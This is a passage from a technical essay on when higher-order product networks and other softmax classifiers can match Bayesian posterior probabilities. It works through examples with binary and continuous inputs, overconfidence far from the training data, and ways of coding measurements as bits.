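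Taking logarithms brings the exponents down as multipliers. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms then gives

$$\begin{aligned}\ln\rho(x_1,x_2)={}&\ln\rho_{00}+x_1\ln\frac{\rho_{10}}{\rho_{00}}+x_2\ln\frac{\rho_{01}}{\rho_{00}}\\&+x_1x_2\ln\frac{\rho_{11}\,\rho_{00}}{\rho_{10}\,\rho_{01}}\end{aligned}$$

This has the form of a HOPP score for two inputs. A factor for three bits has eight values and eight exponents, and the same steps turn its logarithm into a sum of products of up to three bits. Adding the logarithms of all the factors gives the full HOPP formula, which completes the proof.

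### A formula for the weights

Cowsik and Clark note that explicit formulas for the weights exist, but they do not give them. One way to find the formulas is to switch the inputs on one at a time. Let f(S) be the score that Bayes' rule requires when the inputs in the set S are 1 and all others are 0.

When every input is 0, all the products vanish, so the constant must equal f(∅), the required score for the all-zero pattern. When only input i is on, the score is the constant plus $w_i$, so $w_i = f(i) - f(\varnothing)$. When i and j are both on, the constant and both single weights are already fixed, and the weight on the product must make up the difference:

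$$w_{ij}=f(ij)-f(i)-f(j)+f(\varnothing)$$

Continuing in this way gives a rule of inclusion and exclusion for any set S of inputs:

$$w_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,f(T)$$

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. For three inputs, the triple weight is the score for 111, minus the scores for the three patterns with two 1s, plus the scores for the three patterns with one 1, minus the score for 000.

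This construction gives a second proof that doesn't need the factors. Each new pattern adds exactly one new weight, so one can always choose that weight to make the pattern's score correct without changing the scores of earlier patterns. The construction also shows that there is only one solution, because K bits have $2^K$ patterns and a score has $2^K$ weights.

The underlying algebra is older than the HOPP. Psaltis, Park and Hong (1988), in *Higher Order Associative Memories and Their Optical Implementations*, showed that replacing a binary vector with the list of all products of its distinct entries yields orthogonal vectors. If the entries are −1 and 1, the lists for patterns x and y have the inner product

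$$\prod_i(1+x_iy_i)$$

This inner product is zero whenever the patterns differ in any entry, so a weighted sum of the products can set each pattern's score independently. With entries of 0 and 1, the lists are no longer orthogonal but are still linearly independent, which is enough for an exact match.

The theorem therefore holds for inputs that take only two values, whether or not those values are 0 and 1. If a hospital codes sex as 1 and 2, the network can still match the posterior exactly, with different weights.

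### A two-bit example

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and each case has two bits. In class A the bits usually agree, and in class B they usually differ.

| Pattern | Probability in A | Probability in B | Posterior of A | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.386 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.386 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.386 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.386 |

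With two classes it's enough to find weights for the log-odds. The constant is the value for 00, which is 1.386. Each single weight is −1.386 − 1.386 = −2.773. The weight on the product is 1.386 + 1.386 + 1.386 + 1.386 = 5.545. (The sums use unrounded values.) The network therefore computes

$$1.386-2.773\,x_1-2.773\,x_2+5.545\,x_1x_2$$

For the pattern 11, the sum is 1.386 − 2.773 − 2.773 + 5.545 ≈ 1.386, so the output is 0.8. The outputs for the other three patterns are also correct.

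Without the product, no choice of weights gives the correct log-odds for all four inputs. In a weighted sum plus a constant, the log-odds for 00 and 11 must add up to the same total as those for 01 and 10, because both totals contain the constant twice and each weight once. The true totals are 2.773 for the first pair and −2.773 for the second.

The best such a network can do under cross-entropy is output 0.5 for every case. Each bit is 1 half the time in both classes, so the only information about the class is whether the two bits agree.

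The same idea extends to more bits. Suppose the odds are four to one for class A when a pattern has an even number of ones, and four to one for class B otherwise. The log-odds of class A are then 1.386 times the product of $(1-2x_i)$ over all the bits, since each bit that is 1 flips the sign. Expanding this gives every product of n bits a weight of $1.386\times(-2)^n$. With 30 bits, any 29 of them give no information about the class. A network that lacks only the product of all 30 bits can again do no better under cross-entropy than to output 0.5. It would need a weight of about 1.5 billion on that product.

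### When fewer products are enough

Cowsik and Clark conclude that a softmax network with no hidden layer can match Bayes' rule "if and only if" it includes products of every order up to K. The example with 30 bits shows why they say "only if". But the condition applies to a network that must be able to match every possible distribution, so a particular distribution may need far fewer products.

The simplest such case is when the inputs are independent within each class, which is the assumption behind naive Bayes. All the factors beyond the single-input ones then equal 1, so the log likelihood is a plain weighted sum.

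Independence is more than the network needs, however. The output depends on differences between class scores, so an interaction that is the same in every class cancels. Suppose the patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 in class A, and 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in class B, with equal priors. The bits are far from independent. In class A, the second bit is 1 in 87.5% of cases where the first is 1, but in only 50% of cases where the first is 0. Yet the weight on the product is ln(0.7 × 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1)) = 1.946 in both class scores, so it drops out of the log-odds:

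$$-1.946+1.946\,x_1+1.946\,x_2$$

A first-order network with these weights gives class A exactly the right posterior probability for all four inputs: 0.125 for 00, 0.5 for 01 and 10, and 0.875 for 11.

Naive Bayes gets this example wrong because it counts the overlap between the two bits as new evidence. It sets each weight separately, from how often that bit is 1 in each class, which here is 80% in A and 20% in B. Each 1 in the pattern 11 therefore favours A by four to one. Naive Bayes treats the two bits as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, which gives sixteen to one, or a probability of 0.94, when the true odds are seven to one.

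Cowsik and Clark call the first-order version of their network the naive Bayes classifier, but it shares only the form of that classifier and gets its weights differently. Their training rule changes each weight in proportion to the output error times the input, or product of inputs, that the weight applies to. This is the standard rule for logistic regression, which fits all the weights to the labels together and so can allow for overlap between inputs. Good results from the first-order network therefore suggest only that the interactions between inputs differ little between the classes, or that the differences matter little for the diagnosis. They are not evidence that the inputs are independent within each class.

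Cowsik and Clark say that they minimise squared error, but the weight-update rule they print is the one for cross-entropy. With squared error, the change in each weight would contain a further factor, which in the two-class case is y(1 − y), where y is the output. Both losses are proper, so the mismatch does not change the ideal outputs.

If some input patterns can't occur, fewer products may be needed too. For example, if three bits record which of three sites a tumour came from, exactly one bit is 1, so only three of the eight patterns occur. First-order terms can match any posterior probabilities given those three patterns.

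The "only if" also doesn't apply to networks with hidden layers, which can build products for themselves. Many modern networks use rectified linear units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For two bits,

$$x_1x_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

because the sum exceeds 1 only when both bits are 1. Likewise, the product of n bits is the larger of 0 and their sum minus n − 1. A network with a single hidden layer can therefore reproduce any HOPP on binary inputs exactly, with one hidden unit for each product. Someone who has an ordinary network and binary inputs doesn't need to replace it with a HOPP to get the benefit of the theorem, provided that the hidden layer is wide enough.

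### Patterns that never occur in a class

The proof takes the logarithm of every probability, so it fails when one of them is zero. If a pattern occurs in benign tumours but never in malignant ones, its posterior probability of malignancy is 0 and its log-odds are minus infinity. Softmax with finite scores never returns exactly 0, but it can get arbitrarily close. For example, log-odds of −10 give an output of about 0.00005. Other weights must then also grow, to cancel the large negative value for patterns that should not have it.

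If a pattern never occurs in any class, it has no posterior, and any output will do.

Gernoth's task of classifying nuclides as stable or unstable is an extreme case because every true posterior is 0 or 1. Z and N together identify a nuclide, which is either stable or not. A HOPP with finite weights can approach these posteriors but never reach them. This has little practical effect on the outputs, but the weights never converge and keep growing for as long as training continues.

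### How many weights the theorem requires

A HOPP needs one fewer set of weights than it has classes, because only the differences between class scores affect its outputs. With two classes, it needs one set. The number of weights in each set depends on the number of inputs and the highest interaction order.

| Highest interaction order | 10 inputs | 16 inputs | 30 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
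| 2 | 56 | 137 | 466 |
| 3 | 176 | 697 | 4,526 |
| 4 | 386 | 2,517 | 31,931 |
| All | 1,024 | 65,536 | 1,073,741,824 |

Cowsik and Clark had 30 measurements per patient, so the last column applies. They included products only up to the fourth order and removed most of the weights during training to avoid overfitting (fitting accidents of the training sample). Once a network leaves out products, the theorem no longer guarantees an exact match. The match can still be exact if the missing products have zero weight in the true log-odds, but nobody can tell whether they do from the network's design.

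As the last row of the table shows, a HOPP with every product has exactly one adjustable weight for each possible pattern. It can match any posterior for the same reason that a lookup table with a separate entry for every pattern can. The products are useful because leaving out the high-order ones amounts to a guess that complicated interactions are unimportant, which would be hard to express in a lookup table.

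### What training has to find

Calculating the weights from the formula requires knowing the likelihoods and priors, and anyone who knew them could apply Bayes' rule directly, without a network. Cowsik and Clark acknowledge that "architecture is only part of the story", that the weights must come from examples, and that how closely training approaches the Bayesian values is "in general elusive".

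The HOPP's scores are weighted sums of products that stay fixed during training, so the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the weights. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one, as it can in networks with hidden layers. Using squared error doesn't guarantee this.

Patterns missing from the training data are a harder problem. In the two-bit example, suppose that 11 never appears in training but the other three patterns are so common that the network fits them perfectly. Those three patterns fix the constant at 1.386 and both single weights at −2.773. The product $x_1x_2$ is 0 in every training case, so its weight has no effect on the loss and keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the log-odds for 11 are −4.159 and the network gives class A a probability of 0.015, while the true probability is 0.8. This large error occurs even though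 the network has binary inputs, every product, a proper loss and a perfect fit to the patterns it saw.

With many binary inputs, most possible patterns are missing from the data. The 569 patients in the Wisconsin data could show at most 569 of the 1.07 billion patterns that 30 bits allow. The nuclear data cover a larger share of their possible patterns, but still a small one. Athanassopoulos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, in *Nuclear mass systematics using neural networks*, report good experimental data for more than 2,000 nuclides, while 16 bits allow 65,536 patterns. A network can give correct outputs for the missing patterns only if what it fitted on the observed ones also applies to them.

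The group's work on nuclear masses gives some idea of how much the code affects this. Clark and Mavrommatis's survey compares networks trained on 1,323 nuclides and tested on the masses of 351 others, most of them beyond the edges of the training data. A network with the sixteen-bit code had a typical error of 0.39 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for nuclear masses) on the training nuclides and 3.58 MeV on the others. Another network received Z and N as ordinary numbers, plus two bits for whether each was even or odd. Its error was slightly higher on the training nuclides, at 0.49 MeV, but much lower on the others, at 1.42 MeV. It also had fewer weights, 281 compared with 401.

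This is probably partly because binary digits don't show which numbers are close together. Neutron numbers 127 and 128 are neighbours, but their codes, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in all eight bits, so fitting a network at one does little to help it predict the other. The comparison doesn't test the theorem, because these networks had hidden layers and predicted masses rather than class probabilities, but it does show that a code that allows an exact match can still make it harder to predict cases outside the training data.

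## What is lost when the inputs are continuous

The exact match with Bayes' rule depends on the inputs being bits, because 0 and 1 are the only numbers that equal their own squares. For a bit x, a term in $x^2$ or $x^3$ would only repeat the term in x, so the HOPP loses nothing by using only products of distinct inputs. If x is a continuous input, such as the radius of a cell nucleus, no weight on x can replace a term in $x^2$.

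Counting the input's possible values leads to the same conclusion. A binary input gives two posteriors, which a constant and one weight can always match. A tumour grade of 0, 1 or 2 gives three, and the HOPP can match them only if their log-odds lie on a straight line when plotted against grade. An exact match is therefore no longer guaranteed once an input has three values, even though it is still discrete.

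Cowsik and Clark deliberately left out squares and higher powers when they adapted the HOPP to continuous inputs, so that every product would describe an interaction between different measurements and the interaction orders would stay separate. They note that this makes the HOPP less general than a full polynomial network, and they warn in the appendix that its ability to reproduce Bayes' rule "need not hold" for inputs other than bits.

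If all the inputs but one stay fixed, every product that contains the remaining input is a constant times that input, so the log-odds of two classes change linearly with it. The output can therefore only rise, only fall or stay level as that input increases. But a very low and a very high body temperature can both be signs of sepsis. A HOPP that receives temperature as a single number can't give both a higher probability of sepsis than a normal temperature if the patient's other measurements are the same.

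### Two normal classes with the same mean

In the simplest bad case, two equally common classes differ only in spread. A measurement x has a normal distribution with mean 0 in both, but the standard deviation is 1 in the narrow class and 2 in the wide class. The log-odds of the wide class are

$$\log\frac{\tfrac12\,e^{-x^2/8}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=-0.693+0.375\,x^2$$

The posterior probability of the wide class is 0.33 at x = 0 and 0.94 at x = ±3. It crosses one half at x = ±1.36, and choosing the more probable class is correct 66% of the time.

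A one-input HOPP can only compute log-odds of the form a + bx. Under cross-entropy, its best weights are a = 0 and b = 0, so it outputs 0.5 for every case. At those weights, the slope of the average loss with respect to a is the average of the output minus the label, which is zero because the classes are equally common. The slope with respect to b is the average of that difference multiplied by x, which is zero because x averages zero in both classes. The loss is convex, so no other weights do better.

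Adding more measurements of the same kind doesn't help. With thirty measurements that are independent within each class, any product of them also averages zero in both classes, so the same argument applies to every weight. A HOPP with all 1.07 billion products would still output 0.5 for every case, although Bayes' rule would classify more than 99% of cases correctly. A calibration check would not reveal this failure, because the constant output is perfectly calibrated.

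This example contradicts Cowsik and Clark's remark that the HOPP can represent any input-output function of practical interest. It also explains the degradation they expected. With continuous inputs, the network may be unable to produce the class scores that Bayes' rule requires, however much data or training it gets.

Adding $x^2$ to the network as an extra input would make the match exact. The Wisconsin data happen to include something close to this. The area of a nucleus is roughly proportional to the square of its radius, and so is the product of radius and perimeter. The thirty inputs also include the mean and the largest value of each feature, and the product of those two behaves much like a square. The missing terms may therefore have done less harm there than in the example.

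### Continuous inputs that a HOPP handles exactly

Squared terms matter only if their coefficients differ between the classes. If both classes have standard deviation 1 and their means are 0 and 2, the term $-x^2/2$ appears in both log likelihoods and cancels, which leaves log-odds of $2x - 2$ for the class with the higher mean. A one-input HOPP can match these log-odds exactly.

The same thing happens with many inputs. If every class is normal and all classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the table of variances and covariances, then all the squares and products cancel. The log-odds of class 1 over class 0 are

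$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x+c$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means and c is a constant. This is a plain weighted sum, however strongly the inputs are correlated. As with bits, an interaction that is the same in every class drops out.

If the covariance matrices differ, the log-odds gain a quadratic part:

$$-\tfrac12\,x^{\top}\left(\Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)x$$

The HOPP includes the products of two different inputs that the off-diagonal entries of the matrix in brackets multiply, but not the squared inputs that the diagonal entries multiply. It is therefore exact for two normal classes only if the two inverse covariance matrices have the same diagonal, which means that each input's variance, given the other inputs, must be the same in both classes.

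For example, let two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6 in class A and −0.6 in class B. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of A are $1.875\,x_1x_2$, so the posterior of A is 0.87 when both inputs equal 1. A second-order HOPP can match these log-odds at every point, whereas a first-order network would again always output 0.5.

In *Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks*, Ito and Srinivasan (2001) point out that many familiar distributions have log-odds that are low-degree polynomials, linear for binomial classes and quadratic for normal ones. They also list gamma distributions as linear, but this is true only if the classes share a shape parameter. Otherwise the log-odds also contain a term in log x.

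### Overlapping uniform classes

A score of the wrong shape can also ruin calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common classes. The input is uniform between −3 and 1 in class 0, and between −1 and 3 in class 1. The posterior probability of class 1 is therefore a step function, equal to 0 for inputs below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

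Logistic regression fitted with one input and two classes is the same model as a one-input HOPP. Its output has to be a smooth S-shaped curve. With unlimited data, the slope that minimises cross-entropy is about 1.45, so the output climbs from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, while the true posterior stays at one half. Only half of the cases with an output of 0.75 belong to class 1, but all of those with an output of 0.85 do.

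| Output | Value for x between −1 and 1 | Average cross-entropy | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Best logistic regression | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.42 | No |
| True posterior | 0.5 | 0.35 | Yes |

Logistic regression could have produced the constant 0.5, which is calibrated, by setting its slope to zero. Training produces the S-shaped curve instead because it has a lower loss. As expected with a proper loss, the curve is much closer to the posterior overall, but it is still not calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues use the example to correct a common belief. They cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, which says that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimises this loss directly.

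Here too, the error comes from the model's fixed form, which does not allow for a correction to its outputs. Błasiok and colleagues expect networks with more layers to do better because the extra layers can apply such a correction.

### How hidden layers supply the missing curves

A hidden unit applies a curved function h to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the curvature is enough to build a square. Take two units, one computing h(1 + δx) and the other h(1 − δx) for a small number δ. When their outputs are added, the parts proportional to x cancel, and what remains is nearly

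$$h(1+\delta x)+h(1-\delta x)-2h(1)\approx\delta^2h''(1)\,x^2$$

When h is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and δ is 0.1, an output weight of −413 on each unit closely reproduces the two-normals example. The network gives the wide class a posterior of 0.33 at x = 0 and 0.934 at x = 3, where the true value is 0.936.

Ito and Srinivasan used this idea to prove that, with d inputs and quadratic log-odds, d + 1 hidden units are enough to approximate the log-odds as closely as one likes. This improved on the 2d units in Funahashi's 1998 proof for normal classes. The user doesn't have to specify which family of distributions the data come from. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and Ito and Srinivasan note that training may still get stuck in a local minimum. They also average the approximation error over the input distribution, so large errors at rare inputs count for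 little.

Richard and Lippmann's simulations on two artificial problems, each with one continuous input, show that training can find such weights. The first problem had three normally distributed classes with equal variances and different means, and a HOPP could also match their posteriors. In the second, each of two classes was a mixture of two normal distributions, with means −4 and 2 for class 1 and −2 and 4 for class 2. The posterior of class 1 crosses one half three times as the input increases, so a one-input HOPP would fail badly.

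The outputs of a network with 24 hidden units, trained on 4,000 cases per class with each case presented only once, were close to the true posteriors in both problems. Most of the simulations used squared error, but a softmax version trained on cross-entropy did equally well, and slightly better where class 1 of the two-class problem was rare. These results are direct evidence that outputs can still be read as posteriors when the inputs are continuous.

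The good results depended on the set-up. The estimates got worse when Richard and Lippmann cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 cases per class, and when they cut the hidden units to 12 and then 4. Accuracy was also fairly sensitive to the training step size, which they chose carefully. They plot the comparisons as curves and don't give a summary number for the error.

Estimates were worst where an input was improbable under every class. Errors there hardly affect the average loss, so training does little to remove them. The ordinary hidden-layer network gave the best estimates in these regions. A polynomial network, which unlike the HOPP uses powers of a single input, gave erratic ones. The outputs of a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a fixed centre, fell quickly to zero whatever the true posterior was. Adding units with centres in the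 sparse regions didn't help and often made the overall estimates worse.

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, studied networks closer to current practice, softmax networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) trained on cross-entropy with continuous inputs between 0 and 1. They proved how fast the estimated class probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows, under conditions on the true probabilities. A separate term in the error accounts for any gap between the loss that training reaches and the lowest possible loss.

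Probabilities near zero cause most of the difficulty in that analysis. Cross-entropy is infinite if a network gives probability 0 to an outcome that occurs. A very flexible model can do this when a small sample happens to contain no examples of a class in some region. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber therefore cap the loss. Their convergence rates also depend on how often the true probabilities are close to zero, as they are for clear photographs.

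None of these results makes the match exact. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate a curve. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with ten hidden units on samples of $x^2$ between −1 and 4 and found errors of up to 0.27. In another test, they kept the network's width fixed and increased the training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.40 to 0.05, mostly because the network placed its bends better.

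Rocha and colleagues regard the lack of exactness as a basic defect, but its effect on probabilities can be negligible. In the two-normals example, an error of 0.27 in $x^2$ would shift the log-odds by 0.10. That would change a probability by at most 0.025, which is too little to affect most decisions.

The number of inputs is a more serious concern. Rocha and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below ε over a region with d inputs takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ straight pieces. An error of 0.01 would take about 10 pieces with one input and $10^{30}$ with thirty. This is the worst case, where the function curves in every direction. Real posteriors are often simpler, but good results with one input don't guarantee good results with thirty. The binary theorem has a similar problem, since representing the posterior exactly for thirty bits can take more than a billion weights.

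### Far from the training data

Guarantees that networks can approximate continuous functions also have limits. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the standard theorem for compact sets, which are closed and bounded regions of the input space. According to *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023), networks can approximate every continuous function uniformly only if the size of the inputs is bounded in advance. Over an unbounded space, a network with one hidden layer can still approximate any continuous function that approaches zero as the inputs grow large.

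Outside the region that the training data cover, a ReLU network extends its outermost linear pieces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the softmax output for one class approaches 1. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so αx eventually enters one and never leaves it. From there on, each class score is a constant plus a slope times α, so the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in every direction.

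Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't change the limit. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise samples. When a network has many input variables, even a bounded region can contain inputs that look nothing like the training data.

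The theorem also doesn't cover the smooth functions that many networks use in place of ReLU. Rocha and colleagues tested one of these, GELU, on extrapolation and found that the network still drifted away from the true curve on both sides. But Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values for each input, keeps the class scores bounded. Networks that use it this way can't become arbitrarily confident, though their outputs can still be very close to 1.

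High confidence far from the data can be correct. For two normal classes with equal variances, the true posterior approaches 0 or 1 at the extremes, so a ReLU network that extends its last linear piece behaves correctly there. Hein and colleagues proved that the softmax outputs of RBF networks become almost uniform far from the data. They consider this the proper behaviour, but it would be wrong in the equal-variance example.

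For other populations, the network's outputs can be far from the posterior. Let class A have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and class B mean 3 and standard deviation 1, with equal frequencies. The posterior of B rises to 0.90 at x = 4, then falls to 0.67 at x = 6 and 0.02 at x = 8, because extreme values come mostly from the wider class. Only about one case in 740 lies above 6. A network might fit the rise below x = 4 and extend it, giving B a probability near 1 where A is far more probable. Whether this happens may depend on a few training cases.

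If an input could never come from the population at all, such as random noise given to a digit classifier, it has no posterior to match. A uniform output is then a useful signal that the input is unfamiliar. Several remedies aim for this:

- **Training on noise.** Hein and colleagues trained networks to give uniform outputs on noise images and on small, deliberately misleading changes to them. Test error barely changed. The factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes. By their own theorem, no training method can remove the effect entirely.
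- **A guarantee built into the model.** *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a model, called CCU, whose outputs are close to uniform far from the data and still confident near it.
- **Averaging over weights.** Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a normal distribution on the weights of a two-class network. Far from the data, the score and its uncertainty grow at the same rate, so the averaged output settles at a value below 1. Treating only the last layer this way is enough.
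- **Uncertainty that grows faster.** That value can still be too high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) therefore added a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which brings the output down to uniform.
- **An extra class.** Rashid and colleagues added a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score uses the squares of the last hidden layer's values, so it eventually overtakes the scores of the ordinary classes.

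These methods make a network safer with unusual inputs, but they don't generally make its outputs better estimates of P(class | x). When the true posterior does approach 1 at extreme inputs, as it does when the classes have equal variances, pulling the output towards uniform makes the estimate worse.

Binary inputs have a finite number of possible patterns, so they can't lie arbitrarily far from the training data, and the scores have a largest value. But the network can still give a badly wrong output for a pattern missing from the training data, because it is extrapolating, just as when a straight line is extended too far. The earlier two-bit example shows this error.

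### How much of the claim survives

Cowsik and Clark were right that without binary coding, their network, the HOPP, is no longer guaranteed to have weights that match Bayes' rule. With continuous inputs, the effect depends on how much the true log-odds curve along individual inputs. It ranges from none, for normal classes with equal covariance, to a complete loss of information, for normal classes that differ only in spread.

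The claim doesn't carry over to neural networks in general. The proofs for proper losses hold for any kind of input, so the loss is not an obstacle. A network with enough hidden units can approximate the posterior over the range where data are plentiful, and in the simulations, training achieved this with one input. The approximation is not exact, but the remaining error can be too small to affect any decision.

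Continuous inputs alone are therefore no reason to reject the posterior reading. For a HOPP or a logistic regression, a simple test is to add the square of each measurement as an extra input, retrain, and see whether the loss on held-out cases falls. A clear drop means that the original scores had the wrong shape. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the shape was right, because the staircase in the overlapping-uniforms example is symmetric and adding a square would not improve the fit there.

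## Turning measurements into bits, and what the breast cancer experiments showed

The HOPP can match Bayes' rule exactly when its inputs are bits, so someone with continuous measurements might convert them into bits before training. Cowsik and Clark tried this in the last of their experiments. After the conversion, the network can exactly match the posterior given the bits, but this may be far from the posterior given the measurements.

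### The posterior given a code

A code here is any fixed rule c that turns a measurement x into the numbers the network receives. Two patients with the same c(x) get the same output, however much their measurements differ. The proofs for proper losses then apply with c(x) in place of x, so the ideal output is

$$P(\text{class}\mid c(x))=E\big[P(\text{class}\mid x)\;\big|\;c(x)\big]$$

This is the average of the full posteriors over all cases that share the code. It is calibrated, but it may be much less informative than the posterior given x.

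Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and +1. The log-odds of the upper class are 2x, so its posterior is 0.55 at x = 0.1, 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.993 at x = 2.5. Now suppose the network receives only the sign of x, as a bit that is 1 when x is positive. x is positive in 84.1% of upper-class cases and 15.9% of lower-class cases, so the ideal output for the upper class is 0.841 for every positive x and 0.159 for every negative one. A patient at x = 0.1 gets the same 0.841 as a patient at x = 2.5, although their posteriors given x itself are 0.55 and 0.993.

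This loss shows up in cross-entropy but not in accuracy. Both networks are right 84.1% of the time, because the best guess from the full measurement also depends only on the sign of x. With logarithms to base 2, the average cross-entropy is 0.514 bits per case when the network receives the full measurement and 0.631 bits when it receives only the sign, compared with one bit for an output of 0.5 for each class.

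Radio engineers meet the same problem when a receiver has to work out from a noisy voltage which signal arrived. Singh, Dabeer and Madhow (2008), in *Capacity of the Discrete-Time AWGN Channel Under Output Quantization*, calculated how much information about the signal survives when the receiver rounds the voltage. For two equally likely signals, one minus this information is the average cross-entropy in bits. With signal and noise equally strong, they found that the sign alone preserves 0.3689 bits, which gives the cross-entropy of 0.631 above. Three well-placed thresholds preserve 0.4552 bits, for a cross-entropy of 0.545, and so recover about three-quarters of the information lost by keeping only the sign. Seven thresholds lower the cross-entropy to roughly 0.522.

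How much information a single threshold loses also depends on how much the classes overlap. *Transceiver Design with Low-Precision Analog-to-Digital Conversion* (2008) gives a formula for the information in the sign, which depends only on how often the sign is wrong. If the class means are 3.2 standard deviations either side of the threshold, the sign carries 0.99 of a possible one bit. If they are only 0.56 either side, it carries about 68% of the information in the full measurement. Thresholding loses the largest share of the information when the evidence is weak, which is also when a probability is most useful.

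Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, splits the squared error in a way that isolates this loss. Write Ψ(x) for the posterior given the measurement and Ψ(c) for the posterior given the code. Then

$$E[\Psi(c)(1-\Psi(c))]=E[\Psi(x)(1-\Psi(x))]+E[(\Psi(x)-\Psi(c))^2]$$

The left side is the squared error of a network whose output equals the posterior given the code. The first term on the right is the error that remains even with the full posterior, and the last is the grouping loss. In the example, these three numbers are 0.1335, 0.1124 and 0.0211. The typical distance between the sign-based probability and the full posterior is the square root of 0.0211, or about 0.15. Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because 0.841 and 0.159 are already the correct averages of the full posterior for the two signs.

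### When a code loses nothing

The grouping loss is zero when cases that share a code also share a posterior, so that P(class | x) = P(class | c(x)) for every x that can occur. Tasche calls such a code sufficient. A sufficient code can discard much of the input, as long as nothing it discards is relevant to the class. Tasche notes that the posterior itself is a sufficient code, but using it requires already knowing it.

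The overlapping uniform classes from the previous section have a sufficient binary code. Their posterior changes only at −1 and 1, so two bits, one for whether x exceeds −1 and one for whether it exceeds 1, preserve all the information x carries about the class. A HOPP with these bits as inputs can approximate the true posterior arbitrarily closely, while logistic regression on x itself could only produce an S-shaped curve. In the example with means −1 and +1, the posterior changes with every change in x, so no finite set of thresholds is sufficient.

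A code that loses information can still improve a network's outputs. The two normal classes that differ only in spread, with standard deviations 1 and 2, are an example. A HOPP that receives x as a number can do no better than output 0.5 for every case. If a first-order HOPP instead receives two bits, for whether x exceeds −1.36 and whether it exceeds 1.36, it can give the wide class a probability of 0.38 between the thresholds and 0.74 outside them. Its accuracy is 66%, the best possible. These outputs are cruder than the true posterior, which ranges from 0.33 to nearly 1, but the gain from letting the score vary nonlinearly with x outweighs the information lost.

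### Four ways to write a number in bits

The choice of code determines which products the HOPP needs and how it handles values that are rare in the training data. The table compares four codes for a single measurement. "Order needed" is the highest interaction order the HOPP needs to assign an arbitrary posterior to each interval.

| Code | Bits | Intervals | Order needed | Bits that differ between neighbouring intervals |
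|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven thresholds | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot intervals | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Binary digits | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 to 3 |

With one threshold, values just either side of it get different outputs, while values far apart on the same side get the same one.

A thermometer code uses several thresholds, with one bit for each that records whether the measurement exceeds it, so the bits switch on in order as the measurement rises. Products of bits from the same measurement add no information, because a value above a higher threshold is also above every lower one. The weight on each bit is the jump in the score at that threshold. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses this code because two values one threshold apart differ in exactly one bit, while values far apart differ in many. It places the thresholds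 at quantiles of the training data, so each interval holds about the same number of cases.

Thermometer codes also give sensible scores in an interval with no training cases. The bits for the thresholds at its two ends are always equal in training, so gradient descent changes their weights by equal amounts. If both weights start at zero, each ends up with half the total jump, and the score in the empty interval lies halfway between the scores on either side.

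One-hot coding gives each interval one bit, and only the bit for the interval that contains the measurement is 1. *Spectral Haar Binarizer* (2026) describes one-hot bits as tests of local ranges and the other code's bits as tests of ordered thresholds. The one-hot codes for any two intervals differ in two bits, whether the intervals are adjacent or at opposite ends, so they contain no information about order. If an interval has no training cases, its weight keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, the score there is just the constant, which may be unrelated to the scores in neighbouring intervals.

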